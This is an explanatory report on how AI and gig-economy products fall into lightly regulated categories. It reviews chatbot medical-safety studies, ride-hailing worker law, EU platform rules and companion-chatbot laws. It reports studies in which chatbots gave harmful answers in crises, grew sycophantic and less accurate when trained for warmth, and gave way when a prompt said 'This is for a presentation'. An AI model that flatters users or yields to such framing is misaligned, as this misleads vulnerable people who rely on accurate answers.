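General assistants have become less likely to tell users that they are not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

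The decline is real, but its starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers in 2024. The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, so advice to see a doctor did not count. They also report that disclaimers fell to 1.05% of answers about medical images, but this does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays, and the four 2025 models average about 10% across all the images.

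Arbitrage is a poor explanation for this decline in disclaimers. A disclaimer supports a maker's claim that its chatbot is not a medical device, so a company worried about its legal category would want to keep the disclaimer. Developers may have considered disclaimers less necessary as the models improved. In the tests with images, models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Users may also have found them annoying.

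Other safeguards improved without a change of category. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) found that GPT-5-nano was less likely than the older GPT-4o-mini to give harmful answers to people in a mental health crisis. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond much better when a simulated teenager says directly that they want to die, but still have trouble with hints. When researchers played a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", some chatbots missed the meaning. In another test described in the review, a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm received harmful content 44% of the time.

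### ChatGPT Health and the effect of the test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's health product could tell people how soon to get care. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether relatives played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

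ChatGPT Health wrongly told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%). This figure received a lot of attention, but the 64 responses came from only four cases, each involving either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a further 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

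In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the original 60 cases. On the four emergency cases, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompts. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they asked for a single-letter answer to the same rewritten messages, the figure was 21%.

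The free answers were often better than the 50% suggests. Every answer scored as an error recommended same-day care, and many added when to go straight to the emergency department. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. So a test that reduces a detailed answer to one of four letters can make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is, and a regulator using such a test to approve products could reject a good one.

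In the retest, a health product was also no better than general ones at judging urgency. On the original versions of the 60 cases, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of urgency 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the six general models.

The format is a less likely explanation for Ramaswamy and colleagues' results on suicide risk. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results. Across 14 cases about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four. This safeguard was unreliable, since a laboratory result has no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

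General models may do better with psychiatric emergencies than with the asthma case. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the 15 models together gave advice that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 emergency responses, or 5.5%. Of the models' 786 wrong answers overall, 97% recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies, but it would frighten many people and waste the hospital's time.

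### Chatbots built for therapy

Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash did better than general-purpose models in most of the company's own tests. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash and six general-purpose models with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the prompts, and the general-purpose models to between 18% and 52%. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, which has an interest in the result.

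Ash's advantage on self-harm was fragile. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation" to the prompts, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 10%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash's 10.5%. Some of Ash's safety also came from answering fewer questions directly. The GPT-5 models directly answered all the suicide questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. The comparison used the general models without the safeguards their makers add to finished products, so ChatGPT itself might have done better.

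The researchers also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from late 2025. Software flagged 800 of them for possible suicide risk or self-harm. A separate safety program had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 of the rest. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six in which the user was at risk, and Ash had offered resources in all six. From this sample, the researchers calculate that Ash fails to offer resources to a user at risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But most of the 600 conversations had nothing to do with suicide. For users at risk, six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%. The 77 out of 80 is more reassuring, though that result measures only whether Ash offered help, not what happened to the users.

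Ash is nevertheless a counterexample to the claim that a lighter category means weak safeguards, because Slingshot added these protections without going through device review. There is also some evidence that chatbots like Ash help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that specialist chatbots can produce small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, but that both specialist and general models respond inconsistently to prompts about suicide. The Therabot trial can't settle how safe such chatbots are in a crisis, because it used human monitors.

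### How thoroughly companies test authorized devices

A heavier category may also guarantee less than people expect. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorized between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only tests on data from past patients, and those for 93 reported no testing at more than one site. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorized devices, or 43%.

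Most of these devices analyze medical images, and the FDA may have seen evidence that it did not publish. But many makers get their devices to market by showing that they are similar to an older device, rather than by showing in a trial that patients benefit. Makers of authorized devices still have duties that makers of wellness apps don't, such as reporting injuries. Whether an authorized therapy chatbot would respond better in a crisis would depend on whether the FDA required its maker to test for that.

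### Why these tests do not isolate the category

Brewster and colleagues found that companion apps and general assistants behaved very differently. Different legal duties can't explain this gap, because the two were about equally unregulated at the time. They finished their analysis in July 2025, before Australia, California and New York introduced their chatbot rules. Fraser and colleagues write that regulators had until then treated companion chatbots as low-risk.

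The products also differ in purpose, underlying model, business model and users. A companion app has to stay in character, which can conflict with interrupting a conversation to recommend a crisis line. A small company may use a cheaper model. The tests use the same simulated users for every product, but makers will have adjusted their products to suit the people who pay for them.

One difference, a chatbot's warmth, is easier to isolate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained a second version of each of five models on real conversations, with the replies rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. The warm versions' error rate on questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user sounded sad. Both versions refused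 harmful requests about equally often, so a check of refusals would have missed the problem. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

In two of the models, just instructing the original version to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The maker of a companion app could therefore make a good model less reliable with a few sentences of instructions, without removing any safeguard or changing the app's legal category.

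Warmth is not entirely separate from the category, though. If device rules would have forced a company to test its warm chatbot and correct the errors, then the lighter category is part of the reason those errors reached users. Comparing only equally warm chatbots would leave out this part of the category's effect.

### An audit that would help

A better test would compare products that share an underlying model but are in different legal categories. Many companies build on the same few commercial models, so researchers could look for a general assistant, a companion app and a wellness app that use the same model. They could add a medical device once the FDA authorizes a suitable chatbot. Where companies keep their choice of model secret, a regulator might be able to require them to disclose it.

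The researchers would also send the prompts directly to the model, without any company's instructions or filters. Suppose the model alone answers 70% of the prompts safely, the device 80% and the wellness app 60%. The device's maker has then raised the share of safe answers by 10 percentage points, and the wellness app's maker has lowered it by 10. Without testing the model alone, the researchers couldn't tell whether the device's maker had made it safer, the app's maker had made it less safe, or both.

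*SIM-UT* (2026) does the reverse, keeping the product the same and changing the model. It compared a medically trained model with ChatGPT and Claude in each of three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. Making both comparisons would show whether the choice of model or the company's own changes matter more.

The researchers could start with prompts from the open-source test in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote its ten user profiles, which range from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from very open to guarded. Ten profiles are too few for this audit, but clinicians could write more in the same way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend preparing the user's answers in advance so that a chatbot can ask questions before it gives advice. Clinicians should rate the chatbots' answers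 without knowing which product gave them, and should count both dangerous and needlessly alarming answers as failures.

The number of prompts depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose one product gives safe answers to 80% of prompts and the other to 60%. The usual standards allow a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and require an 80% chance of finding a real one. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of prompts per product:

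n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78

The researchers would need about 80 prompts per product to tell 80% from 60%, and about 290 to tell 80% from 70%. Because both products get the same prompts, the researchers could compare them prompt by prompt. If one product fails and the other doesn't on 30% of the prompts, about 57 prompts would be enough to tell 80% from 60%.

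The 80 prompts have to be independent, so each must describe a different situation. If a chatbot misjudges an asthma attack once, it will probably do so again when only the patient's race changes. If each situation appears in k versions whose results have a correlation of r, the number of responses needed grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With 16 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 8.5, so the 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health are equivalent to only about eight independent ones. At the same correlation, an audit with five versions of each situation would need 48 situations and 240 responses to match 80 independent prompts.

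Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for this problem. The 415 emergency responses they studied came from 28 situations and 15 chatbots, so they give a range of 1.8% to 15.9% for the 5.5% error rate. If all the responses had been independent, the range would have been roughly 4% to 8%.

Using more prompts doesn't make up for testing too few companies. The Singapore test has 480 conversations with companion apps, but they come from two companies, so it is much better evidence about Character.AI and Replika than about companion apps in general. An audit of one wellness app and one device would have the same weakness. A better audit would include several such pairs, preferably each from a single company, as Happify's pair once was.

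Companies choose their own categories, and those that go through device review may be more careful to begin with. Researchers could account for this difference by testing the same product before and after its maker moves it to another category. If its answers became safer only when the maker began preparing for device review, the category would be the likely cause. If its answers were already just as safe, the review would only have confirmed the company's earlier work.

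## Do rules catch up once a product has many users?

Regulatory arbitrage gives a company little more than a head start if lighter regulatory categories usually close within two or three years, but the advantage may be permanent if the company's users can keep the category open. In July 2025, when pediatricians were rating how companion apps answered simulated teenagers, no American state had a companion chatbot law in force. New York had one by November. Drivers for ride-hailing apps waited about six years for California's legislature to decide whether they were employees, and voters then reversed the decision. Drivers in most of Europe are still waiting for an answer.

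### Three tactics for outgrowing regulators

Barry and Pollman identify three tactics used by companies whose plans depend on changing the law. The companies start selling in a legal gray area without asking permission, grow until a ban would be unpopular, and turn their customers into a political force.

New technology makes gray areas easier to find, because a company can argue that legislators could not have had its product in mind. Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, its first city, and later paid its drivers' fines in Paris. The investor Yishan Wong argues that a startup might take this risk because, if the violation is fairly minor, lawsuits may destroy the company but its officers have little to lose personally.

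Fast growth helps companies because regulators are slow. Officials have to notice the product, argue about the existing law, draft a rule, pass it and enforce it. Wong expected Airbnb to be a viable business worldwide before they could finish. Low prices speed up growth and also win political support, since each new customer may object to losing the service. When New York's attorney general decided in 2015 that the fantasy sports sites FanDuel and DraftKings were breaking the law, DraftKings replied that it had more than half a million customers in the state.

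Uber went further that year, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap its growth. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which always showed a 25-minute wait for a car and directed users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. In Virginia, after the motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, which let the company keep operating before Virginia had changed any law.

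Regulators sometimes acted quickly on passenger safety. In September 2013, about a year after Lyft launched, California's utilities commission required ride-hailing companies to carry insurance and check drivers' backgrounds. It did so by creating a new legal category with fewer duties than taxis had, which made the companies' lighter treatment official.

### Worker status in California

Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010 and treated its drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid sick leave. In April 2018, in a case about a delivery company called Dynamex, California's Supreme Court adopted a strict test of contractor status. AB 5, a state law that took effect in January 2020, extended the test. A company must treat a worker as an employee unless it can prove three things:

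- the worker is free from the company's control, in practice as well as on paper;
- the work is outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is the hardest for Uber to meet, because its drivers' work, carrying passengers, looks like its usual business. Uber and Lyft replied that they were technology platforms and refused to reclassify anyone. In California, Uber also changed its app to show drivers the destination before they accepted a ride, stopped penalizing them for refusing rides, and tested letting them set their own prices. These changes helped Uber argue that drivers were independent, but they also gave drivers some real independence.

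California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020, and in August a judge ordered them to treat drivers as employees. The companies threatened to stop operating in the state, won more time on appeal and campaigned for Proposition 22, a ballot measure to make drivers contractors again. Gig companies spent $224 million on it, according to a CalMatters headline quoted in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*. Uber sent its drivers a message that they could dismiss only by pressing "Yes on Prop 22" or "OK". In November 2020, 59% of voters approved the measure. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to it in July 2024, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024).

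In exchange, Proposition 22 guarantees drivers at least 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for "engaged" time, from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is online for 40 hours but engaged for 26. The guarantee is 26 × $18, or $468, while an employee would earn at least $600. The guarantee equals an employee's minimum pay only if the driver is engaged for 1/1.2, or 83%, of the time online. Drivers also get 30 cents a mile for expenses and, if they drive enough, money toward health insurance.

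Estimates of what drivers earned in 2021 range from $6.20 to $34.46 an hour. The higher figure comes from a study funded by the companies, which included tips, counted only engaged time and ignored the cost of the car. The lower one comes from a study funded by opponents of Proposition 22, which used the records of 21 volunteers and subtracted expenses and the value of the benefits that employees receive. Because the methods differ so much, the two figures are little help in judging whether Proposition 22 left drivers better or worse off.

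The law caught up with Uber in California, but for less than a year. Barry and Pollman wrote before AB 5, but what happened to the law supports their argument that popular companies can use customers to defeat a rule. Few startups, however, could afford a $224 million campaign, even if they split the cost with four competitors.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five as independent contractors. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives both figures and argues for faster action. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. A directive binds national governments, which must then write its requirements into their own law.

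The directive creates a rebuttable presumption of employment. If a worker who disputes their status points to facts indicating that the platform directs and controls the work, the court or agency presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, courts must look mainly at how the work is done, including how algorithms organize it, whatever the contract calls the relationship.

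The presumption doesn't extend to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to apply it there. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, it covers only the period from that date, so it can't help a courier claim unpaid wages from before then. Each country also uses its own definition of control. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warns that the directive leaves governments "significant leeway".

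A separate set of duties concerns automated management. Most of them protect self-employed workers too, so a platform can't avoid those by calling its workers contractors. Platforms must explain which data their systems use and how much weight the main factors have. They may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a reply within two weeks.

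Governments had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which a Hungarian news report lists with them (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, but it acts slowly. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive that was due in 2021.

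### Old laws and slow enforcement

Some rules on automated management applied to platforms before the directive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and it protects contractors and employees equally. On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking it, because Uber's systems had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involved. Uber plans to appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations.

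The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. It concerned conduct between 2018 and 2022, so the GDPR already applied, but the €825 million fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the conduct ended. Drivers who lost their income in 2019 needed enforcement of the existing law more than a new one. The fine may still deter other companies, because an amount that large is hard to treat as a cost of doing business.

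### The first companion chatbot laws

Replika, one of the first popular companion apps, launched in 2017. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and released phone apps in May 2023. There is no agreed date for when companion chatbots as a group became common, but 2023 is a reasonable choice.

The EU AI Act required little more of companion chatbot makers than telling people they were talking to a machine. Stricter rules came within a few months of each other in late 2025, after reports of suicides and other harm. Regulators seldom move so fast on a consumer technology. Fraser and colleagues think regulators still have a chance to shape companion chatbots before they are fully entrenched.

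New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025. It covers AI systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that companies must tell users they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year of maximum penalties would total about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in its best month.

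California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. It imposes similar duties on disclosure and crises, and adds protections for users the company knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Unlike New York's law, it lets people who have been harmed sue the company themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. They can therefore act even if the attorney general has other priorities.

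Both laws exempt chatbots for customer service and some kinds of practical work. New York's exemption covers systems mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could claim this exemption even if many customers use it for companionship, so the new law itself contained a more lightly regulated category.

New York has since narrowed that gap. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. A chatbot for customer service or for research and technical help is exempt only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). The exemption therefore depends on what the chatbot can do, whatever its maker says it is for.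 The law prohibits 12 kinds of features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. Some are obviously harmful, such as promoting suicide. Others are ordinary selling points, including simulated emotions, flattery and using something a child said the day before (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026).

The second law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected child as a separate violation, the penalties for 1,000 children could reach $25 million. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general can also ask a court to shut down a chatbot. In September 2026, California also adopted a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

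Enforcement has been much less visible. By early December 2026, no public case under New York's 2025 law or SB 243 had attracted attention, although officials may have warned companies privately. Authorities have mostly relied on older laws. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of the risk to children, and fined it €5 million in 2025. The eight states suing OpenAI are using consumer protection law. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general joined other states in going through the bankruptcy court to seek child safety conditions on Character.AI's sale.

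Chatbot companies have not yet stopped such laws by mobilizing users as Uber did. Children can't vote, and few adults would publicly defend chatbots that flatter their users. But attachment to a chatbot could become a political force. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A law that took a popular companion chatbot away from adults might meet more resistance than one that protects teenagers.

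### Slower progress on medical and high-risk AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices creates no duties. In comments on the paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to avoid sharp lines between classes of device.

The FDA can take years to get from a discussion paper to final guidance. In April 2019 it published a discussion paper on AI devices that change after sale, and its final guidance on planning such changes came out in December 2024, more than five and a half years later. At that pace, final guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032. The agency has also tried a faster approach, though it isn't specific to generative AI. TEMPO, a pilot announced in December 2025, lets selected makers of digital health devices, including some for mental health, offer products before authorization while they collect data on the results.

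Better guidance would make the device route more predictable and perhaps quicker, reducing the financial advantage of the wellness route. But the paper concerns devices, so any rules that result from it would not apply to a chatbot that qualifies as a wellness product. Unless the FDA also changes its wellness policy, makers will still be able to choose between the two routes.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed its high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. That is a legitimate reason, since a company can't easily follow a rule without knowing what would satisfy it. But people who apply for jobs through AI systems will wait another 16 months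 for protection that the Commission first proposed in April 2021.

### How long the rules took

The table's counts start at the approximate beginning of mass use. For ride-hailing in the United States, 2014 is a cautious date because nearly half a million riders had signed Uber's petitions by the end of that year.

| Product and issue | Mass use from about | First binding rule aimed at the issue | First enforcement of that rule |
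|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, insurance and background checks, California | 2014 | September 2013 (before mass use) | January 2016 (about 2 years) |
| Ride-hailing, worker status, California | 2014 | January 2020 (about 6 years) | May 2020 (about 6 years) |
| Platform work, worker status, EU-wide | 2015 | December 2026, in four countries (about 11 years) | None yet |
| Companion chatbots, New York and California | 2023 | November 2025 (2 to 3 years) | None reported |
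| General-purpose AI models, EU | 2023 | August 2025 (2 to 3 years) | Commission able to fine from August 2026 |
| AI in hiring, EU | 2021 or earlier | December 2027 (at least 6 years) | Not yet possible |
| Generative AI medical devices, US | None authorized for mental health | General device law only | None specific to generative AI |

The table covers only a few cases, and the dates are debatable. Counting from Replika's launch would make the wait for a companion chatbot law eight years instead of two or three. The table also leaves out products that never got a rule, so it probably makes regulators look faster than they are.

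Rules seem to follow publicized harm more closely than numbers of users. New York's first chatbot law took effect 13 months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images followed the scandal over Grok, though an app called DeepNude was already making fake nudes from photographs of women in 2019. Worker status produced no comparable scandal. It also affected the companies' costs much more than a crisis referral does, so they had more reason to fight regulation.

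A short delay in regulation can matter a great deal while a product is growing fast. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users and that number doubles every six months. It has 1.6 million users after two years and 6.4 million after three. If a rule arrives after three years, people will have used the chatbot for about 4.5 million user-years without it, 3.5 million of them in the third year. A rule one year sooner would have covered about three-quarters of that use, though growth rarely stays this fast.

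### Tests of what a product does

A legislature can base duties on what a product does, so that makers cannot choose its category through their claims. New York's second chatbot law does this, and so does SB 243, whose duties depend on whether a chatbot is capable of meeting a user's social needs. The maker of the stress chatbot would have the same duties even if it called the product a diary or a game.

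Such a test can cover too much. AB 5 applied to musicians and freelance writers as well as drivers, and California ended up exempting about 100 occupations. Before the law took effect, Vox Media ended contracts with about 200 freelance writers and editors and said it would hire 20 employees instead. New York's new definition could also cover a general assistant that helps with homework, and its provider would then have to check users' ages or treat every user as a child.

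Companies can also redesign a product to fit an exemption. New York's second law exempts a research assistant if it can't discuss anything else. Read literally, the law could deny the exemption to an assistant programmed to offer a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide. A regulation could fix this by stating that crisis referrals don't count as another topic. Without one, the legally safest design might be one that leaves out crisis referrals, which would be worse for users.

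### Presumptions

A presumption keeps the same categories but makes the company prove that it belongs in the more lightly regulated one. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 100 couriers dispute their status. In 40 cases the facts clearly show employment, in 30 they clearly show self-employment, and in 30 they are evenly balanced. Then 40 couriers win if they have to prove employment, and 70 win if the platform has to prove self-employment.

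But someone has to bring a case. If those 100 couriers are the only ones out of 10,000 to do so, and the presumption leads to 30 more wins, it changes the status of 0.3% of the workforce, unless the platform or an inspector applies the rulings to everyone else. Under the directive, national authorities should open cases themselves when they suspect misclassification, which could help if they have enough staff.

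Legislators could apply the same idea to chatbots. If more than, say, 5% of a chatbot's conversations concerned mental health, the law could presume that the company intended it for that purpose, however the company advertised it. The company would then have to show that it had neither designed nor promoted the chatbot for such use. Unlike a courier's working day, these conversations are visible mainly to the company. It might avoid measuring what people talk about, so the law would also need to require the measurement. Reading conversations about mental health also raises privacy problems.

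### Anti-circumvention clauses

An anti-circumvention clause covers arrangements that legislators could not list in advance. For example, a 2016 EU directive against tax avoidance requires tax authorities to ignore an arrangement if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality and one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. Under a similar clause in device law, the FDA could disregard a wellness label that the maker had adopted mainly to avoid review.

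The maker would reply that "wellness" sells better than "treatment", which may well be true. The FDA would struggle to prove the maker's purpose unless an internal message contradicted that explanation, as messages at Done Global contradicted its executives. Companies that chose the label honestly also couldn't be sure how a regulator would interpret their motives years later.

A narrower clause avoids the question of motive by covering one known way around the rules. The Platform Work Directive requires governments to give people hired through an intermediary the same protection as those who work for the platform directly. Otherwise a platform could respond to the presumption of employment by having a subcontractor employ its couriers. This is already a problem in German food delivery, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting there.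 The upper house of Germany's parliament has also suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. But a narrow clause works only against the methods legislators already know about, and companies can look for others.

Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care for companion chatbot providers that would not depend on a list of forbidden features. A company could breach it by ignoring a kind of harm that legislators had not foreseen. Such a duty is harder to design around than a definition, but it is vaguer, and companies might not learn what it required until a court ruled on someone's injury.

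## Is governance weakest where deployment is largest?

If companies place AI products in more lightly regulated categories and those products then grow fastest, the AI that people use most should have the fewest enforced duties. Nobody keeps a register of both the users and the legal duties of AI products, so researchers can't yet test this on the whole market. But there are usable figures for three comparisons: general chatbots with authorized medical devices, driver assistance with driverless taxis, and the largest AI developers with smaller ones. The more widely used product has fewer duties in health and driving, but the largest developers have more duties than smaller ones.

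### How to score a product

Deployment needs a unit that suits each field: people per week for health products, miles for cars, and users for AI developers. The scale below rates governance by giving each product 0 to 2 points on each of four measures, for a maximum of 8.

| Measure | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before launch | None specific to the product | The company must publish or file something | The company needs permission |
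| Duties after launch | None specific to the product | The company must report serious incidents | It must also report routine performance or follow operating rules |
| Independent testing | No outsider has to check | An authority reviews the company's evidence, or tests by agreement | The law requires outsiders to run tests |
| Enforcement | No authority has forced a change | An authority has brought about a change | An authority has stopped a product of this kind |

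Laws on negligence and deceptive advertising earn no points because they apply to every product in the comparison. Voluntary company tests also earn no points, however good they are. A product that scores 0 may therefore still be safe, and people may still be able to sue its maker. Weighting the four measures equally is crude, and another scorer could reasonably change several of the scores by a point.

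### Medical questions and medical devices

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In January 2026, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported a daily figure of over 40 million, with health care making up more than 5% of all messages. Both counts come from OpenAI, are worldwide, and include people who want help with an insurance plan or an exercise routine, so fewer ask for something like a diagnosis.

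The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. The agency last updated it on September 4, according to its log of device announcements, *CDRH New* (2026). In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker published by the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) counted the entries on September 29 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) also gives a total of 1,614. Of these devices, 1,230 are for radiology, and 1,553 reached the market through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to an older one.

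The true number of authorized AI devices is probably higher. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list's page on the FDA site, says the list isn't comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Mesko also writes that the FDA hasn't authorized any device with a language model, which seems to conflict with its clearance of UpDoc, the diabetes app that Steptoe described.

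None of these sources counts patients, so an entry may be software that hundreds of hospitals use every day or a product with hardly any users. UpDoc received clearance on December 23, 2025, and was only entering its first deployments at health systems six months later, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). As a rough guess, if every American had one AI-read scan a year, the devices would reach about 6.5 million people a week. ChatGPT would match that if Americans made up just over 2% of the 300 million users.

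The devices score 5. Their makers need the FDA's permission before launch (2) and must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions afterwards (1). The FDA reviews the makers' evidence but seldom demands a trial on patients (1). Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three were evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The devices get 1 point for enforcement because makers regularly recall or correct medical devices under the FDA's supervision, though most recalls in the agency's log are for hardware such as ventilators and heart pumps.

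General chatbots score 0 for their medical answers. OpenAI says hundreds of physicians help it design tests and that physicians extensively tested the health feature it launched in July 2026, but no law required this. The chatbot laws in New York and California cover crises and children, not the accuracy of medical answers. Nine states have sued OpenAI, but no court or regulator has yet made it change how ChatGPT answers medical questions.

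A rule that covered only dedicated health products would miss much of this use. OpenAI first offered its health feature as a separate space within ChatGPT. Even among people with access to it, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in the app. Many had started on another topic, such as recipes.

### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.95 million a year earlier. Its cars drive about 29 million miles a day with the system on, according to Particle.news' *Tesla’s FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk’s Data Target*. That rate is consistent with the total of nearly 12 billion miles that EVWire reported in July.

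Waymo's driverless taxis cover about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is about 0.55 million miles a day, so Tesla's system drives more than 50 times as far. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At Waymo's current mileage per car, the larger fleet would drive 250 million miles a quarter, less than a tenth of what Tesla's customers now drive with its system.

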